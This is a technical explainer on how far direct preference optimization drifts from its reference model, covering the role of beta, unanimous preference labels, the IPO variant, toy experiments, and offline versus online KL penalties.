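# How far direct preference optimization drifts from its reference model despite the beta parameter

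## What beta is meant to control

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model to human preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established way to train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers have since used DPO or its variants on many popular models, including Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B, according to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online introduction to RLHF.

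DPO's characteristic setting is a positive number called β (beta), which developers commonly treat as the control for how far training can move a model from its starting point. This interpretation comes from the objective behind DPO, and the derivation shows how much of it still applies to the loss that developers minimize.

### The penalized objective

Both methods usually start from a model already trained on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model. Drift here means how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's.

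Both methods also learn from preference data. For each prompt x, the dataset holds a chosen response, y_w, which is labeled as better, and a rejected response, y_l. In the textbook setup, the reference model writes both responses, but developers often reuse public datasets whose responses may come from another model.

RLHF uses these labels in two stages. It first fits a reward model, a network that assigns a score r(x, y) to a response y. It then trains the language model, written π, to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from the reference model, π_ref:

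maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from π. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It equals zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as π puts probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because an unpenalized model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

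### From the objective to a loss on pairs

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by β and reversing the sign turns the task into minimizing the average, over responses from π, of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the normalizer, the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimize then becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, the best model is π_opt.

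The formula is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible response to compute Z(x). DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

DPO then uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about how people choose. It sets the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ equal to σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid function. Both rewards contain the term β · log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt x, so it cancels in the subtraction.

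What remains contains only the probabilities that the two models assign to the two responses. DPO puts the model in training in the place of π_opt and fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood. The loss on one pair is

−log σ(β · Δ), with Δ = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The margin Δ is the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses under the trained model, minus the same gap under the reference model. The expression β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is called the implicit reward, and it takes the place of the separate reward model used in RLHF. A response whose probability has not changed since the start of training has an implicit reward of zero.

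### What the equivalence requires

The same distribution minimizes this loss and maximizes the penalized objective only if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with finite rewards, so that either response in a pair wins some of the time. If a fraction p of judges prefers the first response, the loss averaged over their votes is lowest when σ(βΔ) = p, which gives a margin of Δ = log(p/(1 − p))/β. A split of about 73 to 27 gives a margin of 1 at β = 1 and of 10 at β = 0.1. A margin of 10 multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 22,000. If every judge agrees, no finite margin minimizes the loss at any β.

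The data also have to cover the space of responses. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, takes the form β · log(π / π_ref) for some model π, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. The right model therefore exists within the family DPO searches, but a finite set of pairs may not single it out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) states that full coverage is impossible in practice and that preference datasets cover a minuscule part of the space of prompts and responses, so many different models can tie for the lowest loss.

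Finally, the derivation assumes that optimization is exact and finds the best possible distribution separately for each prompt. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so a change that improves one answer alters others, and training ends after a set number of passes through the data or when a validation score stops improving.

These conditions matter more for DPO than they might for RLHF, because the DPO loss has no separate KL term. RLHF subtracts β · (log π − log π_ref) from the reward of each response that the model samples during training, so a response whose probability has climbed far above its reference level loses reward, whether or not anyone has judged it. DPO draws no samples, and the reference model enters the loss only through its probabilities for the two stored responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly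 integrated" through the reference model. The constraint is implicit because closeness to the reference is a property of the ideal endpoint, and no individual training step enforces it.

The gradient, the direction in which each step moves the model, makes this concrete. For one pair it is

−β · σ(−βΔ) · (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))

A step against this gradient raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so Δ = 0 and the weight σ(−βΔ) is one half, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns. As βΔ grows during training, the weight shrinks and the updates slow. Growth in the KL divergence slows them only to the extent that it increases the margin Δ.

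### The usual reading of β

For a fixed reward, the closed-form optimum moves further from the reference model as β decreases. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimal model gives the better one a probability of 55% at β = 5, 73% at β = 1, and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. The KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.005 to 0.11 to 0.69.

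Software documentation repeats this as a description of training. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide offers values between 0 and 2, where higher values are more conservative, favouring previous behaviour, and lower values are more aggressive. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* says that the reference model limits deviation from the initial distribution, and PyTorch documentation describes the frozen model as a regularizer against over-fitting to the preference data. Lambert makes the strongest claim, that the KL distance in DPO is "static" and set explicitly by β, because the method steps exactly to the solution that β defines. This is true of the ideal optimum, but applying it to a finite run on a finite dataset assumes all the conditions above.

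In the loss, β multiplies both the trained model's log-probability gap and the reference model's gap, so lowering it does not change their relative weight. Cho shows this in *Continued musing on DPO* by writing the loss with a separate coefficient for each gap and pointing out that the original method forces the two to be equal. A Cerebras code comment, which gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for β, is therefore loose in stating that training ignores the reference model as β approaches 0. The comment makes better sense applied to the optimum, where a small β requires margins so wide that the reference model's gap hardly matters.

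Experiments also support the usual reading. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) describes β as the strength of the KL regularization. Its experiments tested values from 0.1 down to 0.005 on two 7-billion-parameter models, using 64,000 pairs of responses scored by GPT-4. At smaller values, the model built on Mistral 7B gave a larger share of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) very different probabilities from the reference model's. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, rose from 14.03 at β = 0.1 to 16.25 at β = 0.01, then fell to 12.36 at β = 0.005. The other model, built on Llama 2, degenerated altogether at β = 0.005.

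Papers differ on whether a larger β means a model closer to the reference or farther from it. In statistical physics, β customarily stands for an inverse temperature, and authors who follow that convention write the optimum with exp(β · r) instead of exp(r/β), so a large β means a model far from the reference. The training library EasyDeL also describes β confusingly, saying that it controls deviation from the reference model but that higher values make training "focus more on preference matching". The 2024 paper by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues uses β in the usual sense in its loss, but also for an unrelated constant in a formula relating quality to KL divergence. Here β always means the coefficient in the DPO loss as written above.

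### Four measures of drift

"How far the model has moved" can refer to several quantities, and they need not agree.

The reverse KL per response, which appears in the RLHF objective, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over complete responses sampled from the trained model. Measuring it requires fresh samples, which DPO training does not otherwise produce. The reverse KL per token divides the same total by the length of the response. A divergence of 12 per response comes to 0.4 per token if responses run to 30 tokens, and to 0.04 if they run to 300. Rafailov and colleagues cite evidence in the 2024 paper that responses grow longer during DPO training, so the per-response figure can rise while the per-token figure stays level. The token statistic of Liu and colleagues resembles the per-token measure, but it is not a reverse KL because they computed it on stored responses from a validation set.

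The forward KL swaps the roles of the two models, averaging log(π_ref / π) over responses sampled from the reference model. It is sensitive to the loss of responses that model used to give, while the reverse KL is sensitive to the appearance of responses the reference model almost never gave. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 50% and training moves them to 99% and 1%. The reverse KL is 0.64 and can never exceed 0.69, even if the second response disappears entirely. The forward KL is 1.61 and has no upper limit. If the reference model instead gives them 99.9% and 0.1% and training evens them out, the reverse KL is 2.76 and the forward KL is only 0.69.

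The easiest measurement to obtain is the change in the chosen response's log probability, log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)), averaged over stored pairs. Both terms are already in the DPO loss, so training software can log it without extra computation. The 2024 paper connects it to the forward KL. If supervised fine-tuning used the chosen responses, they look roughly like samples from the reference model, and the average change is approximately minus the forward KL. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so by this reasoning the chosen responses should lose probability on average as the model moves away from the reference. This justification does not apply when the chosen responses come from some other model and the reference model never trained on them.

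In the 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues measured drift in one experiment, as reverse KL per response. Models had to continue IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment. The team fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, which gave six pairs per opening. They ran DPO at β = 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and compared it mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, at target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Every 100 training steps, they recorded the average reward and KL divergence on test prompts. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

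That frontier of reward against KL shows how much reward a method obtains for a given amount of drift, but not how much drift a given β allows. On the larger tasks, Reddit summarization and single-turn dialogue, the researchers measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's output to a baseline and did not compare KL. They set β to 0.5 for summarization and to the default of 0.1 for dialogue, and they note that they did not meaningfully tune it for summarization. The labels in the sentiment test also departed from the theory. The classifier ranks a given pair the same way every time, so these pairs had none of the split votes that keep the optimal margin finite under the Bradley-Terry model.

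## Unanimous preferences in a three-response example

Preference data usually has labels without any disagreement, like those from the sentiment classifier. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of datasets either rely on a single rater or publish only the raters' combined verdict. Each pair then has one winner and one loser, and people training on the data don't know what share of people would have preferred the winner.

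In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue that β has no effect on the DPO optimum when preferences are unanimous. They propose a variant, identity preference optimization (IPO), in which β keeps its effect. They support this with a short proof and with experiments small enough to check by hand. The proof holds, but two of the experiments do not match the data the paper gives for them.

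### Infinite rewards and small samples

Suppose every judge prefers response y to response y′. The Bradley-Terry model then requires σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = 1. The sigmoid reaches 1 only in the limit, so the reward gap must be infinite. The optimum of the penalized objective multiplies the reference model's odds between the two responses by exp(gap/β), and an infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite. The losing response therefore has zero probability, whether β is 0.01 or 100 and however likely it was under the reference model.

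Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which RLHF and DPO measure preferences. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, both methods maximize the average logit, log(p/(1 − p)), minus the KL penalty, where p is the probability that a response beats its opponent. The logit rises by 0.41 when p goes from 50% to 60%, and by the same amount when p goes from 99% to 99.33%. It has no upper limit, so the logit of a response that nearly always wins can outweigh a penalty of any strength.

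Real unanimity is rare, but small samples often produce unanimous labels. Azar and colleagues use a true preference of 0.8 as an example. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, and in a fifth of such pairs the label favours the response that most people like less. With two independent labels per pair, both agree 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04), and with three, all agree 52% of the time. Whenever the labels are unanimous, the optimum for those labels gives the losing response zero probability, while the optimum for the true preference gives it some.

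Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against confusing a preference that all of humanity shares with a single rater's vote. They note that a universal preference does imply an infinite ratio, while a single vote calls for a better estimate of the true share of people who hold the preference, for instance from more raters. That is sound statistical advice, but the DPO loss contains only the stored labels, so it has the same minimum in both situations.

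### A loss with a finite target

IPO keeps the KL penalty and changes what the model maximizes. The reward of a response becomes its average win rate g(y), the probability that a judge prefers it to an opponent drawn at random from the distribution that generated the data. The objective is

maximize E[g(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so no reward gap can exceed 1 and the penalty always counts for something. The solution has the same form as before, with g in place of r, and the optimal margin between two responses is

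Δ = (g(y) − g(y′)) / β

One could train a model toward this margin by ordinary regression, minimizing the squared difference between the two sides over random pairs. The obstacle is that g is an average over all possible opponents, and a dataset holds only individual verdicts. Azar and colleagues proved that the verdicts are enough. Let I be 1 if the judge preferred y and 0 otherwise, and replace the target by I/β:

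average of (Δ − I/β)²

For a single pair this target is wrong, but the two regressions have the same minimum. Expanding either square gives Δ², a product of Δ with the target, and a term that does not involve the model, so only the products could make the minima differ. The margin Δ is u(y) − u(y′), where u is the log ratio of trained-model to reference-model probability, so each product splits into two terms that each contain u for only one response. Averaging each term over the other response replaces the verdict I with the win rate g. Both products then equal the average of (2g(y) − 1) · u(y), divided by β. The argument requires that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

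Each stored pair enters this regression twice, once as (chosen, rejected) with I = 1 and once as (rejected, chosen) with I = 0. Half the sum of the two terms is

½ · [(Δ − 1/β)² + Δ²] = (Δ − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The last term is a constant, which leaves the IPO loss on one pair:

(Δ − 1/(2β))²

IPO thus regresses the margin onto a fixed target of 1/(2β). Below the target, the gradient widens the margin, as in DPO. Above it, the gradient changes sign and narrows the margin, which never happens in DPO when a pair has only one label. The published paper also multiplies the loss by β, a factor missing from an earlier version under the same title (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023). This factor changes the size of the training steps but not the location of the minimum.

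If a fraction p of judges prefers the first response of a pair, the IPO loss averaged over their votes is p · (Δ − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p) · (Δ + 1/(2β))². This loss is lowest at a margin of Δ = (2p − 1)/(2β), and the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of log(p/(1 − p))/β. The table gives both margins in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm.

| Share preferring the winner | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 |
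|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | unbounded | 5.0 | unbounded | 0.50 |

DPO's optimum can be very far from the reference model even without unanimous preferences. On any pair where four judges in five agree, the optimum at the common setting of β = 0.1 shifts the log-odds between the two responses by 13.9 nats from the reference model, which multiplies the odds by about a million. A shift of 3 nats would multiply them by 20.

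The same β also does not mean the same strength in the two methods. For nearly even votes, the DPO margin is about four times the IPO margin, so part of any difference between them at equal β would disappear if DPO ran at a β four times as large. In the last row of the table, however, no rescaling of β makes the DPO margin finite.

IPO's margin is finite but can still be wide. When the reference model rates two responses equally and the preference between them is unanimous, IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, IPO ends almost where DPO does, but with IPO the user can move away from that point by raising β.

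### Training runs on three responses

To check that training reaches these optima, Azar and colleagues ran both methods on a toy problem with one prompt and three possible responses, a, b and c. The model consisted of one adjustable number per response, which a softmax function converted into probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.01, using nine pairs per step, drawn with replacement from the dataset. They repeated every setting with ten random seeds and found almost no variation between seeds.

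The dataset contained each pair of responses once, with a preferred to b, b to c, and a to c. DPO converged to a model that always gives response a, at every β tested. With IPO, the model stayed closer to the reference as β rose.

The IPO loss for this dataset is simple enough to minimize on paper. For a uniform reference model, the margin between a and b comes to 1/(3β), and so does the margin between b and c:

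| β | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| 1 | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.0% |
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

With three responses, DPO can have no finite optimum even if some responses both win and lose, as b does here. This happens exactly when some group of responses has beaten at least one response outside it and has never lost to one, because raising the rewards of all the group's members together then always lowers the loss. Here, response a forms such a group on its own.

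If each pair is judged once, the only other possible outcome, apart from renaming the responses, is a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. No response or pair of responses then wins every comparison against the rest, and the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a must sum to zero. The DPO and IPO losses are both lowest when all three margins are zero, so both methods return the reference model at every β. Azar and colleagues note the cycle and run their experiment on the ordered case.

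A larger test in the paper's appendix is closer to how real preference data fail. It has 1,000 responses, a uniform reference model and judges who are indifferent between any two responses, so the correct answer at every β is to leave the reference model unchanged. Azar and colleagues drew 1,000 verdicts at random. Each response appears in two comparisons on average, and by chance a little under a quarter of the responses should have only wins and about as many only losses.

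They trained for 60 passes through this data and tracked the reverse KL from the reference model. At low β, both methods drifted far from it. As β rose, IPO returned to a nearly uniform distribution, while DPO kept concentrating probability on a few responses that had won by chance. At lower values of β, DPO reduced the probability of some responses that had lost by chance to about e⁻⁵⁷.

In a variant with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 verdicts, the divergence fell to zero for both methods as the number of verdicts grew, and IPO needed only a fraction of the verdicts that DPO did. This fits the small-sample explanation. The true preferences were evenly split, and DPO drifted because the data made them look one-sided.

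### Two results that the printed data do not produce

The paper's third experiment concerns responses that never win a recorded comparison. Azar and colleagues argue that such responses are common when the response space is large and the dataset small, and that DPO drives their probability to zero. The dataset they print contains two comparisons, one in which a beats b and one in which b beats a, and none involving c. They report that the reference model has no effect on DPO's result at any β, while the probability IPO gives c depends on β.

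With those two verdicts, both methods should leave a uniform reference model unchanged, apart from noise in the choice of batches, so neither result follows. The DPO loss on them is −log σ(βΔ) − log σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the margin between a and b, and it is lowest at Δ = 0 for every β. The IPO loss is also lowest at Δ = 0. The number for c cancels from the ratio between a and b, so it receives no gradient from either loss.

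Adding a verdict in which c loses to b would fix the example. Responses a and b would stay equal, DPO would send c to zero at any β, and IPO would hold c at a margin of 1/(2β) below the other two. The text gives some support for adding this verdict, since it describes only the pair of a and c as unobserved. The 2023 version of the paper prints the same two verdicts, so the dataset was not corrected before publication. The general claim about responses that only lose still holds because it follows from the unanimity argument, but the claim about responses that nobody has compared does not follow from that argument.

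The fourth experiment, which Azar and colleagues added to the published version, uses four responses and known preference probabilities. Each entry gives the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
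| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y₄ beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO favours y₄ and DPO favours y₁. They attribute the difference to the 0.99 in the first row, which the logit scale inflates. They also report that DPO, unlike IPO, does not stay near the uniform reference model as β grows.

The explanation is wrong because y₄ also leads on the logit scale, where the row averages are 0.60 for y₁ and 0.82 for y₄. The entry for y₁ against y₂ would have to exceed about 0.996 to reverse the order. Moreover, the average logit determines the DPO optimum only when the Bradley-Terry model holds, and it cannot hold when the preferences contain a cycle, because no set of rewards can reproduce one.

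*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for the DPO optimum that holds for any table of preferences. At the optimum, the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for each response equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the response's reward, so the fitted rewards rank responses by average win rate, as IPO does. With a uniform reference model, and with both members of each pair drawn independently from one distribution, the two methods must therefore rank the same response first.

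For the printed table and uniform sampling, solving the condition gives y₄ a reward about 0.85 above that of y₁. At β = 0.1, the DPO optimum then favours y₄ over y₁ by about 5,000 to 1, and the IPO optimum favours it by about 7 to 1. The two methods agree on the best response, but the DPO optimum is much more concentrated. The DPO optimum responds to β as it should because no entry in the table is exactly 0 or 1. At β = 10, it gives y₄ a probability of only 27%.

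A small, uneven sample of preferences from the table could have produced both reported results, and Azar and colleagues do not describe how they sampled their pairs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that IPO and DPO produce different winners. The three-response run on ordered preferences shows the effect of β more clearly.

### How far the argument reaches

The same paper shows that unanimous preferences also cause this problem in RLHF. Azar and colleagues prove that, whenever the reward-model loss used in RLHF has a minimum, the optimal DPO model and the optimal RLHF model are identical, even if the preferences violate the Bradley-Terry assumption. The proof pairs each reward function with the model that is optimal for it under the KL penalty. The reward function's loss equals that model's DPO loss, and every model has a matching reward function, so minimizing one loss also minimizes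 the other. With unanimous labels, neither loss has a minimum, and fitting the reward model perfectly would also require infinite rewards.

Azar and colleagues therefore need another reason for RLHF's better behaviour in practice, and they suggest that real reward models are underfitted. Early stopping or regularization keeps the reward gaps finite, and the second stage of RLHF then balances these rewards against a KL penalty that works as intended. DPO loses this protection because it skips the separate reward model. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, since all of its runs compare DPO with IPO and none includes a reward model.

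Underfitting could protect DPO in the same way. If reward model training stops when the gap between two responses is 3, the optimal margin at β = 0.1 is 30 nats. DPO has the same margin if its training stops when the implicit rewards of those responses differ by 3. Underfitting therefore helps the two methods equally on this pair, and any advantage of RLHF must come from reward models that stop at smaller gaps or from how the second stage behaves on responses outside the dataset.

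Azar and colleagues concede that early stopping can curb the overfitting, and evidence from language models suggests that DPO runs end well short of the infinite margin. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, using three seeds for each model. They tracked which response in each of 1,000 training pairs the model rated as more probable.

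In the Pythia run that they present in detail, validation loss was lowest when DPO had reversed fewer than 10% of the rankings that the reference model had wrong. At the unanimous optimum, where the margin is infinite, DPO would reverse all of them. They conclude that training ends far from the theoretical optimum in practice. In such a run, the margin depends heavily on the length of training, and the proof about the optimum does not predict how much drift a given β allows.

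The toy experiments also leave out the shared weights of language models. In a table, each response has its own number, so nothing counteracts a unanimous preference. In a language model, two similar pairs with opposite labels can have the same effect as disagreement over a single pair and keep the margin finite. This helps less when the network has enough capacity to fit each label separately, as large models often do. Azar and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work, and Rafailov and colleagues later measured IPO's KL divergence on summarization models.

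### What a bounded margin costs

IPO's fixed target can be too small to change which response is more probable. Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that if the reference model's log probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by more than 1/(2β), a model with zero IPO loss still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. This limit is 5 nats at β = 0.1, a probability ratio of 148, and 0.5 nats at β = 1, a ratio of 1.65.

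Gaps of this size are common, partly because the probability of a whole response shrinks with every token and chosen responses tend to be longer. A smaller β raises the target for every pair, including those that needed no correction, so it permits more drift everywhere. Chen, Malladi and colleagues suggest a separate target for each pair, adjusted to the reference model's gap. They do not regard correct ranking as a measure of a model's quality. A long, good answer can have a lower total probability than a short, bad one without harming what the model writes.

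Ranking by average win rate can favor a response over one that beats it. Chen, He and colleagues prove that, for any fixed way of sampling the pairs, there are preferences under which IPO fails to give the highest probability to a response that beats every other one head to head. Suppose the first of three responses beats both others 51% of the time, and the second beats the third 99% of the time. With uniform sampling, the average win rates of the first and second responses are 50.7% and 66%. From a uniform reference model at β = 0.1, IPO makes the second response 4.6 times as probable as the first, even though the first beats it. DPO also ranks the second response first because its ranking follows the same averages.

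For the same reason, the DPO optimum depends on how the data is collected as well as on β. Chen, He and colleagues prove that the optimum is independent of how often each response appears in the comparisons only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Otherwise, two datasets from the same judges that over-represent different responses lead to different models at the same β, even with unlimited data.

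The limitation of IPO that matters most for drift, which DPO shares, is that its loss depends on the model only through the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) discuss this in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, a preprint that proposes a rival method. They observe that multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves either loss unchanged, so IPO can keep the ratio near its reference value without keeping either probability near its own. Azar and colleagues' appendix contains the same fact in another form. If the data compare only two of three responses, infinitely many models minimize the IPO loss, because the third response can have any probability while the other two keep the right ratio.

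In a tabular example, the reference model is uniform over three responses, and the dataset always prefers the first to the second and never includes the third. At β = 0.1, the IPO target is a margin of 5 nats. Gradient training raises the first response's logit and lowers the second's by equal amounts, stopping at probabilities of 91.8%, 0.6% and 7.5%. The third response loses more than three quarters of its probability, although it was never compared with another response. Under DPO, the margin keeps growing, and the probabilities of the second and third responses both approach zero.

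A model with probabilities of 0.9%, 0.006% and 99.1% has the same IPO loss as the model that training reaches. Its chosen response has very little probability, but the margin over the rejected response exactly matches the target, so IPO, like DPO, does not rule out a fall in the chosen response's probability. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a term that rewards high probability on the examples used to train the reference model, which would make the loss depend on the probabilities of particular responses as well as their ratios.

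## A penalty on stored pairs and a penalty on sampled responses

The DPO loss has no KL term, but its expansion around the reference model includes a penalty on the margin Δ. This penalty applies to the pairs in the dataset, while the KL penalty in RLHF applies to responses that the model generates during training. One penalty can therefore be small while the other is large.

### The loss close to the reference model

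At the start of training βΔ is zero, and while it stays small the loss on a pair is approximately

−log σ(βΔ) ≈ log 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8

The constant log 2 has no effect on training. The term −βΔ/2 falls as the margin grows, so it favours the chosen response over the rejected one. The term β²Δ²/8 is lowest at a margin of zero and rises on both sides, so it penalizes movement in either direction. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the linear term but does not change the squared term. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives the expansion for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO, and calls the squared term offline regularization.

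The preference term is proportional to β and the penalty to β², so a larger β makes the penalty relatively stronger. At a margin of Δ, the penalty's slope is βΔ/2 times that of the preference term. With β = 0.1, that is 5% at a margin of 1 nat and 50% at 10 nats. The penalty has no slope at a margin of zero, so it does not oppose the first training step at any β.

The approximation has its minimum at Δ = 2/β, which is also the target of IPO with a β four times smaller. The exact DPO loss has no such minimum when the labels are unanimous, and the approximation becomes inaccurate at wide margins. At βΔ = 1 the approximation is 0.318 and the exact loss is 0.313, but at βΔ = 3 the approximation is still 0.318 and the exact loss is 0.049.

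The expansion requires only that βΔ be small, although Tang and colleagues describe it as valid while the model does not deviate much from the reference. At β = 0.1, a margin Δ of 10 nats still meets that requirement, so DPO can behave like IPO even after the model has moved far from the reference on a given pair.

### How online training computes the KL penalty

RLHF subtracts β times the log ratio of each sampled response from that response's reward. The log ratio is the sum, over every token in the response, of the token's log probability under the current model minus its log probability under the reference model.

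The average of these log ratios over many samples estimates the reverse KL. An individual log ratio can be negative, even though the divergence cannot. Suppose the reference model gives a chosen response, a rejected response and everything else probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, and the current model gives them 0.18, 0.02 and 0.80. The log ratio is 0.59 for the chosen response, −1.61 for the rejected one and 0 for everything else. Their average, weighted by the current model's probabilities, is 0.07 nats.

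The calculation needs no label or stored response, so it covers whatever the model starts to write. If the model gives a probability of 10% to a response that had a probability of one in a million under the reference, that response makes up about a tenth of the samples, and the penalty subtracts 11.5β from its reward each time, or 1.15 at β = 0.1. Responses that the model has stopped writing do not appear in the samples, so the reverse KL is insensitive to them.

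Tang and colleagues show how closely this penalty resembles the one in DPO. If u(y) is the log ratio of a response, the reverse KL is the average of u(y) over the model's samples. Its gradient is the average of u(y) · ∇log π(y). A second term, the average of ∇log π(y), is zero because the probabilities sum to one.

If we draw two responses independently from the trained model, hold them fixed, and differentiate the squared margin between them, (u(y₁) − u(y₂))², the cross terms average to zero for the same reason, leaving four times the gradient of the KL divergence. The reverse KL therefore has the same gradient as Δ²/4 averaged over pairs sampled from the current model. The published derivation is missing a factor of two and gives Δ²/2, which changes the strength of the penalty but not its direction.

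With the corrected factor, the expansion of the DPO loss lines up with the RLHF objective. Apart from the constant, it equals

(β/2) · (−Δ + β · Δ²/4)

If the pairs were fresh samples from the trained model, the last term would contribute exactly β times the gradient of the reverse KL, as in RLHF. DPO applies the same formula to responses collected before training began.

### Three models with the same loss

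Three possible trained models show how much this substitution matters. The reference model again gives the chosen response a probability of 0.10, the rejected response 0.10 and everything else 0.80. Divergences are in nats.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | Margin | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 2.20 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
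| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.20 | 1.98 | infinite |

Each model makes the chosen response nine times as probable as the rejected one, so the margin is log 9 in every row. At any given β, the DPO loss and the squared penalty are therefore the same for all three models. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.589, of which the penalty accounts for 0.006.

Model A only moves probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. Model B has almost stopped giving either response, and the probability of the chosen one has fallen from 10% to 0.09%. Model C no longer gives any response that the dataset doesn't contain. Reverse KL differs by a factor of 27 across the three models.

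The gap could be much wider, because "everything else" covers many responses. If model B put its 0.999 probability on a single response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, the reverse KL would be 13.8 nats, but the DPO loss would be the same.

One objection is that gradient training starting from the reference would not reach models B and C. If the model is a table with one adjustable number per response, training would reach a margin of 2.20 at probabilities of 0.265, 0.029 and 0.706, with a reverse KL of 0.13.

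However, that outcome depends on the table. The shared weights of a language model can lead training to a different result, and some models have ended up assigning less probability to the chosen response. The network and the optimizer determine which of the tied models training reaches, and β can influence this only through the size and number of the updates.

### Lowering the squared penalty without lowering KL

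Tang and colleagues built a one-dimensional example in which the two penalties differ even with no preferences involved. The reference distribution has three peaks, at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The trained distribution is the reference shifted by an adjustable amount c. The stored data come from three narrower peaks at random positions between −1 and 1.

When the shift c is 0, both the KL divergence and the squared penalty are zero. Tang and colleagues estimated both from 2,000 samples at shifts between −1 and 1 and found that the squared penalty has several other minima, some far from zero. A method that lowers the penalty step by step can stop at one of these minima and leave the KL divergence high.

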